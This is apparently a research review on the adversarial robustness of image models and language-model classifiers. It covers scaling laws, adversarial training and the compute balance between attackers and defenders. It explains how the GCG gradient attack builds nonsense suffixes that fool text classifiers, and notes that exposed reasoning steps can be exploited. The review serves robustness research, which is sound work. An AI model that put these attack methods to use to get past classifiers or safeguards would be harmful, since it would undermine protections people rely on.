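The 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and ChatGPT are now of historical interest. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacked the more recent GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, though newer models have since replaced these too. It used language models to design changes to the texts in four sensitive classification tasks, and reports that the changed texts also fooled models not used in the attack.

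Recent comparisons with simple classifiers mostly use older pretrained models. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (2026), for example, compares a word-count classifier with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The attacker can reword an email but has no access to the model's internals, which is realistic for an attack on a spam filter.

A limited search found no study that uses the same texts to attack both a current prompted model and a classifier trained from scratch. Such a study would have to attack each model directly and have people check the altered texts. It could also separate the effect of pretraining from that of architecture by training the same transformer on the task twice, once from pretrained weights and once from random weights.

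## Does the difference between image models grow with scale?

Larger models, or models trained on more images, might be harder to fool in general. The difference between label-free and supervised models might also change with scale, even if they all improve. Researchers have tested the first possibility far more often than the second.

Larger models make fewer errors when the changes to a picture are visible, such as masks or blur, and models pretrained without labels seem to gain at least as much from size as supervised ones. But even a DINOv2 model with more than a billion parameters lost almost all its accuracy under pixel perturbations of only 1/255 computed from a model's gradients.

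### Thirty-six models under visible changes

Zimmerli and colleagues compared models with between 20 million and 2.9 billion parameters, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used six kinds of change:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- circles laid over the picture at four strengths
- other geometric patterns laid over the picture
- the object cut out and placed on a black or noisy background
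- noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage
- artistic renditions of the same classes, such as paintings and embroidery

Each kind of change counts for one-sixth of a model's overall attack success rate. On average, the changes fooled supervised models 34.3% of the time, self-supervised models 28.4% and image-caption models 27.9%. The largest DINOv2 model did best, at 10.3%.

These averages depend heavily on how the models and tests are grouped. The next table shows them recalculated from each model's published results, first without the artistic renditions and then with four BEiT models counted as supervised.

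| Group | Published average | Without artistic renditions | With BEiT counted as supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 34.3% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Self-supervised | 28.4% | 27.4% | 31.6% |
| Image-caption | 27.9% | 31.2% | 27.9% |

Almost all of the image-caption models' advantage over supervised models comes from the artistic renditions, which fooled image-caption models 11.5% of the time and supervised models 44.7% of the time. No one altered these pictures to cause an error. The image-caption models' web data probably includes many paintings and drawings, as Zimmerli's group also suggests.

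The study counts BEiT as self-supervised because it learns by filling in hidden parts of images. But all four BEiT versions in the study were later fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, and at least three were also trained on labels from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with 14 million images. If they are counted as supervised, the difference between the two groups disappears.

The self-supervised average also depends on DINOv2. Without its four models, the average rises to 34.1%, almost the same as for supervised models. Another self-supervised model, a masked autoencoder with a linear probe, had the highest attack success rate of all 36 models, at 66%. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was only 52.3%, so the features or the briefly trained probe may have been poorly suited to the task. With so few models and such large differences within each group, the averages can't show how training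 without labels affects attack success.

### What the scaling laws predict

Zimmerli's group fitted two equations to the results. With D as the number of training images and P as the number of parameters, they predict an attack success rate, in percent, of

55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀ D

141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀ P

Because a base-10 logarithm rises by 1 when its input grows tenfold, having ten times as many images is associated with a rate about 3 points lower, and having ten times as many parameters with a rate about 13 points lower.

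Larger models usually train on more images, so the first equation may credit the data with an effect that comes from size. A third equation includes both:

137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀ D − 12.53 · log₁₀ P

Going from the 1.2 million images of ImageNet to the 142 million used for DINOv2 raises the base-10 logarithm of the number of images by about 2.07. The first equation therefore predicts a fall of 3.16 × 2.07, or about 6.5 points. The third equation, which holds model size constant, predicts a fall of about 1 point.

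The study includes two models that can test this prediction. The first version of DINO trained on ImageNet and has 87 million parameters, and the second-smallest DINOv2 model has almost exactly the same number. The changes fooled DINO 45.6% of the time and DINOv2 22.1%, a difference of more than 23 points. If the equations are right, the amount of data explains little of this improvement, and most of it must come from other differences, such as the choice of images or the training method.

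The equations describe the average trend loosely. In a recalculation from the published results, the equation for training images explains about 14% of the variation between models, and the equation for parameters explains about 29%. Predictions based on size alone are typically off by about 10 percentage points. For the masked autoencoder, the predicted rate is 33%, half the measured rate.

The separate effect of data is especially uncertain. Its coefficient of 0.46 has a standard error of about 1.6, so a tenfold increase in data might make no difference or might lower the rate by more than 3 points. That standard error is itself too small, because it treats the 36 models as independent, although many belong to the same family. Zimmerli's group tried to separate the effects with principal component analysis, which replaces the two variables with uncorrelated combinations of them. But a fit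 that uses both combinations gives the same answer as an ordinary regression, so this step doesn't help show which variable matters.

Parameter counts are also not quite comparable. The study lists 150 million parameters for a CLIP model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and 88 million for a supervised ViT-B/16. Most of the difference is presumably CLIP's text encoder, which does not process images. Counting only the image encoder would make CLIP look better for its size.

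### Comparing the gap at two sizes

Zimmerli's group did not examine whether the gap between training methods changes with size, but their results for individual models allow a rough check. Several families include a base model and a large one with roughly three times as many parameters. The table shows how often the six kinds of change fooled each model.

| Family | Base | Large | Improvement in points |
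|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT, larger patches | 40.8% | 39.7% | 1.1 |
| Supervised ViT, smaller patches | 37.2% | 31.8% | 5.4 |
| CLIP trained on DFN-2B | 30.4% | 24.1% | 6.3 |
| BEiT | 28.6% | 21.0% | 7.6 |
| DINOv2 | 22.1% | 12.6% | 9.5 |
| CLIP, EVA02 version | 29.7% | 18.5% | 11.2 |

The supervised ViTs gained the least from size. DINOv2's lead over the better supervised ViT grew from 15 points at the base size to 19 at the large size, and the EVA02 version of CLIP increased its lead from about 7 points to 13. If this pattern is general, the gap grows with scale in favour of models pretrained without labels.

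This pattern may not be general, because the table includes only two supervised families, and both use the original ViT design. In the family with smaller patches, the large model also takes larger images than the base model, so its improvement may not come from model size alone.

Other supervised models did much better. The changes fooled SwinV2-L, a later design that processes an image in small windows and was trained on 14 million labelled images, 16.8% of the time. It has 198 million parameters, which puts it between the base and large DINOv2 models. Drawing a straight line between their results on a logarithmic scale gives an estimate of about 16% for a DINOv2 model of that size. DINOv2 therefore has almost no advantage over the best supervised model of comparable size in this study. ConvNeXt-L, a modern convolutional network the same size as SwinV2-L, was somewhat easier to fool, at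 20.7%.

Accounting for size across all 36 models also leaves little difference between the groups. Compared with the rate the size equation predicts for each model, supervised models did 0.9 points worse on average, image-caption models 1.0 point worse and self-supervised models 2.2 points better. If the four BEiT models count as supervised rather than self-supervised, the difference between those two groups reverses, with supervised models 2.2 points better than predicted and self-supervised models 1.9 points worse.

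### Is curation better than volume?

Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that choosing images carefully can matter more than having many of them. Their main example compares DINOv2 with SigLIP, which trained on far more images. They also fitted one equation to models trained on images collected from the web and another to all other models. At the same number of images, the web-trained models were about 6.6 points easier to fool, and by these equations they would need roughly 30 times as much data to match the others.

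But the two groups differ in much more than curation. All the image-caption models were trained on web data, and most classified images zero-shot, while many models in the other group were trained directly on ImageNet labels. The equations also leave out model size. DINOv2 has its own training method, and its success doesn't show how well that method would have worked with uncurated images. Training DINOv2 on 142 million randomly chosen web images would be a much better test of curation.

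The study's CLIP models offer a closer comparison, because six of them have ViT-L/14 encoders.

| Training data for CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, smaller version | 400 million | 27.1% |
| OpenAI's data | 400 million | 26.5% |
| MetaCLIP, full version | 2.5 billion | 24.3% |
| DFN-2B | 2 billion | 24.1% |
| DataComp-1B | 1.4 billion | 23.1% |
| LAION-2B and COYO (EVA02 version) | 2 billion | 18.5% |

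Both the number of images and how they are selected seem to matter. The full MetaCLIP collection has about six times as many images as the smaller version, and the model trained on it was 2.8 points harder to fool, close to the 2.5 points that the simple equation for data predicts. But DataComp-1B, with a little over half as many images as the full MetaCLIP collection, produced a slightly more robust model. The EVA02 result shows that models trained on collections of similar size can differ greatly in robustness, though EVA02's training may also differ in other ways.

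Data selection can also make a model more robust to one kind of change and less robust to another. The DFN-2B model resisted colour changes better than either MetaCLIP model, but the most opaque circles fooled it 87.7% of the time, compared with 83.0% for the smaller MetaCLIP model. Zimmerli's group suspects that the DFN filter removed pictures of partly hidden objects, so the model had fewer of them to learn from. If they are right, which data is better for robustness depends on the changes an attacker is likely to make.

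One of the study's counterexamples is doubtful. Zimmerli's group lists Swin-L, an earlier version of SwinV2-L, as trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, and takes its low attack success rate as evidence that a good architecture can compensate for little data. But the model's 86.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is close to the 86.3% reported in the ARES benchmark by Liu and colleagues for a Swin-L pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The smaller Swin-B, trained on ImageNet alone, had 83.4% in the same benchmark. The Swin-L that Zimmerli's group tested may therefore have trained on about ten times as many labelled images as the study states, although ARES includes no Swin-L with ordinary training on ImageNet alone for comparison.

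### More labelled images

Pretraining can also use labels. Models such as SwinV2-L first train on the roughly 21,000 labelled classes of ImageNet-21K, then on the usual 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Comparing them with models trained only on ImageNet-1K shows the effect of more labelled data while keeping training supervised.

Liu's group made this comparison for three architectures, using AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest perturbation budget that fooled the model, then plotted accuracy at every budget. This avoids relying on a single budget, at which one model may look better by chance.

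Pretraining on ImageNet-21K made ViT and ConvNeXt harder to fool but made Swin easier to fool. Liu and colleagues suggest that ViT benefits because it builds in few assumptions about images, so more data prevents it from learning misleading patterns. This doesn't explain why ConvNeXt also improved, since it is a convolutional network and builds in stronger assumptions.

Part of ViT's improvement might reflect higher clean accuracy, which rose from 75.8% to 84.6% for ViT-B. That can't explain the Swin result, because the pretrained Swin-B was easier to fool even though its clean accuracy also rose, from 83.4% to 85.1%. More labelled data therefore doesn't consistently make models more or less resistant to pixel attacks, even when the labels are of the same general kind.

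The same pretraining helped every architecture on unfamiliar but unaltered pictures. The next table gives average scores over ten test sets. Three resemble ImageNet, and the others contain things such as unusual views, drawings and image damage. The table also includes MAE, the masked autoencoder, in a version with much higher clean accuracy than the one Zimmerli's group tested.

| Training | ViT-B | ViT-L |
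|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| MAE, ImageNet | 48.1% | 53.6% |
| Supervised, ImageNet-21K and then ImageNet | 51.9% | 57.4% |

This is one of the few direct measurements of the gap at two sizes. When both methods used the ordinary ImageNet photographs, MAE's lead over supervised training grew from 12 points to 18. But at both sizes, MAE was 3.8 points behind supervised models pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

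The gap grew in the first case because the supervised ViT did not improve with size. The larger network probably had too few labelled images, or a training recipe that made poor use of them. With more labelled images, the supervised model gained as much from size as MAE did. A growing gap can therefore result from a shortage of labelled data rather than from labels becoming a disadvantage in larger models.

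In Zimmerli's tests, too, more labelled data helped against visible changes. The tests compared two versions of BEiTv2 with the same architecture, one fine-tuned only on ImageNet and the other fine-tuned on ImageNet-21K first. The ImageNet-21K step lowered the attack success rate from 25.4% to 20.1%, but the gain was very uneven. About two of the five percentage points came from images with objects on a smoothly varying noise background, where the rate fell from 61.1% to 23.9%. Random colour changes fooled both versions about equally often.

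### Do larger models resist small pixel changes?

None of Zimmerli's changes were optimised against a particular model, and the researchers themselves suggest repeating the study with attacks that use gradients.

In *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a summary of a fellowship project at the Indian Institute of Science, Parmar found that such attacks can give very different results. Parmar trained linear probes on ImageNet for two DINOv2 encoders and for the large ViT version of the contrastive method MoCo v3. The attacks had a budget of 1/255. The table also shows accuracy on pictures with noise, blur and other ordinary damage.

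| Model | Damaged pictures | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 78.7% | 12.1% | 3.3% |
| MoCo v3-Large | 48.8% | 6.0% | 3.9% |

DINOv2-Giant, which has about 1.1 billion parameters and learned from 142 million images, was 30 points better on damaged pictures than MoCo v3-Large, a much smaller model trained only on ImageNet. It also kept twice as much accuracy under PGD. But its additional size and data gave it no advantage under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where MoCo was slightly ahead.

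The lead of 0.6 points is too small to show that MoCo is better. Both models were close to zero, and the summary doesn't give the number of photographs Parmar used. The fall from 12.1% to 3.3% matters more, because testing with PGD alone would have suggested a robustness that the larger model mostly lacked.

Part of MoCo's weakness under PGD came from the probe's batch normalisation layer, which rescales each feature according to its typical variation. Removing this layer raised MoCo's accuracy from 6.0% to 11.3% under PGD and from 3.9% to 6.3% under AutoAttack, and lowered its clean accuracy by only 1.8 points. For DINOv2-Giant, removing the layer slightly lowered accuracy under AutoAttack, to 3.1%.

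Once training ends, batch normalisation followed by a linear layer is equivalent to a single linear layer, so removing the normalisation doesn't change which classifiers are possible, only which one training is likely to find. Rescaling can give more weight to features that vary little across ordinary images, and an attacker may be able to change those features easily. Whatever the exact reason, this minor choice in the probe nearly doubled MoCo's robust accuracy, a larger effect than the difference between the two encoders under AutoAttack.

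Parmar did not test a supervised model, but Gupta and colleagues found that PGD at the same budget left a supervised ViT-B with 27.5% accuracy. That is more than twice the accuracy DINOv2-Giant kept in Parmar's test, although the supervised model is about thirteen times smaller. The comparison is rough because the two attacks may have used different settings and the models probably divide images into patches of different sizes. Still, it gives no support to the idea that scale has made DINOv2 more robust to pixel attacks than supervised models.

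### Sizes within one family

Comparing sizes within one family avoids some of these problems, because the models share a training method and mostly the same architecture. Çağatan and colleagues tested two sizes of ViT, and the larger one lost less of its accuracy whether it was trained with DINO or MoCo v3. Their study had no supervised ViT for comparison.

Liu's group found that, for models without adversarial training, size had little relation to robustness under AutoAttack. The plots for different sizes of one architecture lay close together. Adversarially trained models became more robust with size, so the effect of size under one kind of training can't be assumed to hold under the other.

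Their benchmark also included supervised and MAE versions of both ViT-B and ViT-L, so it could be used to measure whether the gap changes with size, but they don't discuss the two sizes separately. According to the main text, MAE made models easier to fool, especially at larger budgets, while according to an appendix, it "improves" the robustness of ViTs. The appendix sentence then contrasts MAE with MoCo v3, which it also describes as beneficial, so "improves" is probably a mistake.

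*Dithering Defense* (2026) tested the small, base and large versions of DINOv2 in a system that finds pictures of the same building. Three attacks with a budget of 3/255 reduced average precision to below 1.6% for every size. The paper takes this as confirmation that greater capacity alone offers no protection. The result supports this at that budget, but all three models scored so close to zero that the test could hardly have revealed a difference between them.

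It is also unclear whether the difference grows with scale when a defence protects the models. The defence in *Dithering Defense* reduces the number of colours in an image and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, which disrupts fine perturbations. It worked better for larger models, and the large version of DINOv2 had the best results both with and without an attack.

In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), the smallest version of a defect-detection system did best. The system compares a product photograph with a few pictures of flawless products, and its defence shifts the image randomly by a few pixels. The small model's lead grew under a PGD attack at 8/255. The paper suggests that larger encoders, which have more layers, turn a small change in the input into a larger change in the features.

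That would make larger encoders easier to fool, but they may also separate classes better, which would make them harder to fool. Which effect is larger could depend on the task. Neither study measured the two effects separately, and the results might equally come from how well each defence suits a particular encoder.

DINOv2 can also be very robust to ordinary image changes yet easy to attack. *Beyond Classification* (2025) found that even its small version was robust to blur, JPEG compression and conversion to greyscale, but that a basic PGD attack ruined its performance. *Robustness Tokens* (2025), which used all four sizes, describes DINOv2 as "extremely vulnerable" even to attacks that target its features rather than a specific task. Zimmerli's low attack success rates for this family therefore don't show how it would perform in a white-box test.

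### Architecture can look like an effect of scale

Large label-free models often differ in architecture from the smaller supervised models they are compared with. DINOv2 uses ViTs, whereas the supervised baseline is often a convolutional network such as ResNet-50. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that a small ViT kept 55.4% accuracy when an attack could change each pixel value by up to about a quarter of one colour step, while none of the convolutional networks tested kept more than 30.0%. A ViT's advantage over a convolutional network can therefore be mistaken for a benefit of scale, even when the ViT has only about 20 million parameters.

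Comparisons between CLIP and supervised models with nominally the same architecture give slight evidence that the relative gap shrinks as models grow. In tests by Wang and colleagues, fooling a supervised ResNet-50 took a perturbation about ten times as large as fooling CLIP's ResNet-50. For the deeper ResNet-101, the ratio was about seven. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, especially since the supervised ResNet-101 has less than twice as many parameters as the ResNet-50. CLIP's values are also so small that rounding affects the ratios.

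The tests with masks and artistic renditions suggest the opposite, since supervised ViTs fell further behind in them as models grew. To find out whether the gap under pixel attacks changes with scale, researchers would have to train the same architecture at several sizes, with and without labels, on the same images. Repeating this with more images would separate the effect of data from that of model size. They would also have to run AutoAttack with perturbation budgets small enough that the weakest model still classifies some images correctly.

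## Do larger language models resist attack better?

Size alone does not reliably protect language models from attack. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked text classifiers built on models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. The larger classifiers were much harder to fool on some tasks, but on one task size made no difference. More computing power helped attackers far more consistently than a larger model helped defenders.

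### The same training text at ten sizes

Most of the evidence comes from Pythia, a family of ten language models all trained on the same public text of about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). Differences between them therefore come mainly from their size, unlike differences between Zimmerli's image models. Howe's group also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family trained on up to 18 trillion tokens and then trained further in several stages.

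The researchers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with a classification layer, then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 labelled examples of a task. They used six tasks:

- **Spam:** is this email spam?
- **IMDB:** is this film review positive?
- **Helpful:** in which of two conversations is the assistant more helpful?
- **Harmless:** in which of two conversations is the assistant less harmful?
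- **PasswordMatch:** are these two passwords the same?
- **WordLength:** which of these two words is longer?

All the attacks added text. In the last two tasks, this can't change the correct answer, because the instructions tell the model to ignore anything after the second word or password. In the other tasks it could, so the researchers checked a random sample by hand.

Every model in the study is pretrained, as are the models in later studies of reasoning time. The results therefore show how the models' vulnerability changes with size, but not how size affects the gap in vulnerability between them and classifiers trained only on labels. To measure that gap, researchers would have to train classifiers from random weights at the same sizes.

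### How gradients guide the search for added text

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a message and leaves the rest unchanged. It is a white-box attack. Because a small step along the gradient rarely ends at a real token, GCG uses the gradient only to estimate which replacements are worth trying. If v is the vector of one added token and v′ the vector of a possible replacement, then

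change in loss ≈ (v′ − v) · ∇ᵥL

A single gradient therefore gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary. The estimates are rough because replacing a token is a large step. So the attack runs the model on a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

The added text usually looks like nonsense. The text added to an ordinary work email about a failed download included "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick wretched", but a person would still not call the email spam. Howe's group searched for a separate ending for each message, which makes the attack stronger than searching for one ending that works on all of them.

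They also used two attacks that don't need gradients. RandomToken tries random endings until one works or the attempts run out. BEAST builds a 25-token ending one token at a time, keeping several promising versions at each step.

### Size helps on some tasks but not others

On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on the WordLength task, larger models were no harder to fool. The RandomToken and BEAST attacks produced similarly mixed results.

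In the talk *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, co-author Gleave (2024) called the overall pattern "a mess". He said that the attack's success rate on a task like spam fell from about 90% to 10% across the Pythia family, but that this took a roughly thousandfold increase in size. In the paper, the attack became more successful between 124 million and 6.7 billion parameters, so if he was describing the same experiments, the fall must have come below or above that range.

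An early version of the study, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), was more pessimistic and reported "little to no benefit from model scale" without defences.

In the Qwen2.5 family, size seemed to help on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. The researchers did not run the other two tasks. The differences between sizes were also smaller than in Pythia, partly because the largest Qwen2.5 model tested was only 28 times the size of the smallest, compared with about 1,500 times for Pythia. Howe and colleagues suspect the differences were also smaller because larger models wrote much of Qwen2.5's training text, which may have passed some of their robustness on to the small models. They didn't test this idea.

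Differences in accuracy on unaltered reviews might explain part of the IMDB result. This accuracy rose from 86.1% for the smallest Pythia model to 95.5% for the largest. The attack success rate excludes reviews that a model misclassified before the attack, but a less accurate model probably also classifies more of the remaining reviews correctly by only a narrow margin. On Spam, where size helped less consistently, the smallest and largest models were almost equally accurate (98.0% and 99.0%).

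The success rates are not comparable between tasks because GCG took ten search steps on Spam, IMDB and PasswordMatch but only two on the others. The number of steps differed so that the rates would not all end up near 0% or 100%.

Howe's group and *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) both found that larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attack better on tests of harmful requests, although *Risk Under Pressure* found little benefit against attacks that took few resources. The models had also received safety training, so size may not be the only reason. A trend within one model family from 2024 also can't show whether size predicts robustness among current models, which differ in much more than size.

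### Attack success rises steadily with computing power

Let p be the attack success rate and C the amount of computation the attacker spends on each message. Howe's group found that their results roughly follow

log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ) = a · log₁₀ C + b

The odds of success are p / (1 − p), and doubling C multiplies them by 2ᵃ. For GCG on the spam task, a was roughly between 1 and 1.8 in the Pythia family. If a is 1.5, an attack that works on 10% of messages would work on about 24% after one doubling of computation and about 47% after two.

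If larger models withstood long attacks better, a would fall as models grow. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) report the trend for several tasks in a preprint of their study. The table shows how much a changes when the number of parameters grows tenfold, with R² in brackets. A dash means the preprint gives no value.

| Task | Pythia, GCG | Pythia, BEAST | Qwen2.5, GCG | Qwen2.5, BEAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
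| Spam | −0.08 (0.09) | +0.14 (0.25) | −0.46 (0.33) | +0.25 (0.32) |
| IMDB | −0.42 (0.78) | – | – | – |
| Helpful | −0.33 (0.80) | – | – | – |
| Harmless | −0.24 (0.18) | −0.09 (0.06) | +0.11 (0.04) | −0.24 (0.47) |
| PasswordMatch | −0.02 (0.00) | – | – | – |
| WordLength | +0.07 (0.02) | – | – | – |

Only the GCG results for IMDB and Helpful show a clear trend in favour of larger models. On Spam, the direction of the trend depends on the attack in both model families, so studies using different attacks could reach opposite conclusions. The Qwen2.5 trends are especially uncertain because they are based on only four or five model sizes.

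### Why attack cost is divided by pretraining cost

Attacking a larger model always took more computation in absolute terms, because each step of the attack's search requires running the model. This doesn't show that larger models are harder to fool, since they also take more computation in ordinary use.

To remove this effect, Howe's group divided the cost of attacking one message by the cost of pretraining the model. They estimated the pretraining cost, in arithmetic operations, as

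6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Pretraining on a token and running a search step both take compute proportional to the number of parameters. All Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so a given number of search steps takes about the same amount of compute relative to pretraining at every model size.

For example, pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²² operations for the Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters and about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for the one with 7.6 million. An attack that uses one millionth as many operations takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ on the larger model and 1.4 × 10¹³ on the smaller one. The first attack takes almost 900 times as many operations as the second, but each equals the computation needed to train that model on 300,000 tokens. In the paper, attacks of this relative size succeed about 50% of the time on the spam task.

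The attack often needed more steps to reach the same success rate against larger Pythia models, which made them harder to fool by this measure. It needed similar numbers of steps against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes.

The measure is less reliable for Qwen2.5, because its developers have not published how many tokens each size trained on. Howe's group assumed 18 trillion for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. On those assumptions, the same number of steps is a share about 42% smaller for the smallest model than for the others, so the smallest model looks easier to attack than it would if steps were compared directly. Shares also can't be compared between the two families, since Qwen2.5 trained on at least 35 times as much text as Pythia.

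### What adversarial training changes at each size

Howe's group next trained the classifiers on attacked messages. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 altered messages to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 messages drawn from the pool and the ordinary training set. They increased the attack from 8 search steps to 64 during training. The largest models trained for five rounds and the smallest for 60, so that total computation was similar across sizes.

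On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes, usually with no loss of accuracy on ordinary messages. The success rate of the attack on spam classifiers that used one millionth of pretraining compute fell from about 50% to less than 10%. The paper reports that the training behind this improvement used 0.001% of pretraining compute, but its other plots for Pythia start at larger amounts, so the true figure may have been higher.

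Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to become as robust as smaller ones. But they needed more computation overall because each round took more. The table shows how well smaller and larger Pythia models resisted attacks that differed from those used in training.

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | BEAST | Improved | Improved at a similar rate |
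| Random endings | GCG | Success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% | Improved less |
| GCG at the end | GCG 90% of the way through the message | Improved slowly or stopped improving | Kept most of their protection |
| GCG at the end | GCG at the start | No reliable protection | No reliable protection |

Larger models were more robust when the added text moved a short distance from the end, but not when it moved to the start. The result for text at the start comes from a single training run at each size, because that attack took a lot of compute.

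### Does extra computing favour attackers or defenders?

Suppose the defender uses an amount of compute D on adversarial training, and an attacker then needs an amount A per message to succeed 2% of the time. The relationship between A and D was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, so A grows roughly in proportion to Dˢ for some exponent s. For every Pythia model in the paper's main plot, which covers the spam task, s was below 1, so the attacker gains if both sides double their compute. If s were 0.8, for example, doubling the compute used for adversarial training would force the attacker to use only 74% more.

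The defender also starts out using much more compute than the attacker. In the same plot, adversarial training uses roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² of the compute used for pretraining, and attacking one email uses 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, a difference Gleave describes as orders of magnitude. But the defender trains once to protect against attacks on any number of emails, whereas the attacker needs more compute for each email and, at a 2% success rate, about 50 attempts for each success. Someone who needs a single email to get through therefore has a large compute advantage, but a spammer with a million emails may not.

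Howe and colleagues are more optimistic about much larger models. Adversarial training generally took a smaller share of pretraining compute for larger Pythia models, while attacking them took a larger share. They argue that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

Another result in the same paper makes this less convincing. Large models that started out more robust kept their lead during adversarial training but did not increase it. The paper's conclusion that adversarial training becomes "more and more effective" as models grow is true per training example, since larger models need fewer examples, but not per unit of computation. Larger models need less adversarial training only as a share of their pretraining, which uses more computation.

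If adversarial training doesn't widen larger models' lead, their projected advantage has to come mostly from the robustness they have before that training. Size does not reliably provide this robustness, even on the spam task. The paper also has no plots of attack and defence compute for WordLength, where size gave no protection before adversarial training.

The projection also assumes that attackers keep using the kind of attack the model has trained against. When the attack changed, defenders gained even less from the same amount of computation, and putting the attack text at the start of the message defeated models of every size. Better defences could shift the balance towards defenders. Howe's group points to methods that alter a model's internal features directly during training and find useful training examples with less computation than GCG.

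The main plot stops at 6.7 billion parameters, far below the size of the largest current models. In 2024, before the tests on Qwen2.5, Gleave said of the Pythia results that the balance didn't seem to change much with scale, since larger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit. The later experiments don't extend the range of sizes enough to settle the question.

### Does longer reasoning help?

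A model that writes out its reasoning can use more computation on an answer without having more parameters. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps against attacks, using o1-preview and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, with no adversarial training for the tasks. When the models reasoned for longer, several kinds of attack succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. There were important exceptions, so more reasoning is not a general solution.

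*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also made open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 more robust when the intermediate steps were hidden, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could access those steps. This is possibly because a longer chain of reasoning gives attackers more places to find or cause a useful mistake. Hiding the steps offers only partial protection, because attackers may be able to extract them or exploit tools that the model uses while reasoning.

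*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that longer reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, which may explain why it helps in some cases and not in others. Models that are already robust, for instance because of adversarial training, should then benefit most. Consistent with this, less robust models also began to benefit when the researchers reduced the attack budget, which kept the altered inputs closer to familiar ones. The experiments included models trained without reinforcement learning, a method developers often use to improve reasoning, and white-box attacks on images.

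If the hypothesis is right, longer reasoning works best alongside adversarial training and is a poor substitute for it. Adversarial training requires extra compute once, but longer reasoning requires it for every answer, including those to users who are not attacking the model. The classifiers in Howe's study could not use longer reasoning as built, because their final layer outputs a class without any written reasoning.

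## Does adversarial training remove the difference?

Adversarial training makes image models far more robust with or without labels, but it doesn't always close the gap between models trained with labels and those trained without. If a classifier trained on a few labelled images predicts labels for many more, adversarial training on the predicted labels works almost as well as on true labels. Networks trained adversarially without any labels did about as well on CIFAR-10 as the first supervised version of the method, but worse than later versions. When CLIP was trained adversarially, using class labels gave a clear advantage on the dataset they came from and a much smaller one on other datasets.

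### What the training optimises

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner search is the attack described at the start of this report. In each training step, a few rounds of PGD find a harmful perturbation for the current weights, and the network learns from the altered image. The weights then change, so the attack has to start again at the next step. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training, with these repeated attacks, often adds five to ten times more computation.

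This formula uses the label y twice. The attack changes the input to push the network's prediction away from y, and training then adjusts the network to predict y on the changed input. A method without labels needs a substitute for y in both steps.

### Robust training needs more images, but not always more labels

A network can resist attacks on its training images and still fail on new ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) reports that the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry's group trained classified nearly 100% of its training images correctly under attack, but only 46% of the test images. More training images should help, and unlabelled images are much cheaper than labelled ones.

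Uesato's group split the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack ≤ ordinary error + share of images whose prediction a permitted change can alter

Mądry's network had an ordinary error of about 13% and an error under attack of 54%, so the second part must have been at least 41 percentage points. That part doesn't involve the correct label, because checking whether a prediction is stable requires only the image and the model.

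Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reached the same idea independently and proved that it works in a simple mathematical model. Each example is a list of d numbers, equal to yμ plus random noise, where y is −1 or 1 and μ is a fixed pattern. A linear classifier can estimate μ by averaging the examples after multiplying each by its label. If n₀ labelled examples are enough for reasonable ordinary accuracy, robust accuracy takes more by a factor of roughly

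ε² · √(d/n₀)

With ε = 0.25 and d/n₀ equal to one million, this factor is about 60, ignoring constants and a logarithm. But the additional examples don't need true labels. Suppose the first classifier, trained on n₀ labelled examples, assigns a guess ỹ to each unlabelled one. The average then becomes

(average of ỹ · y) · μ + average of (ỹ · noise)

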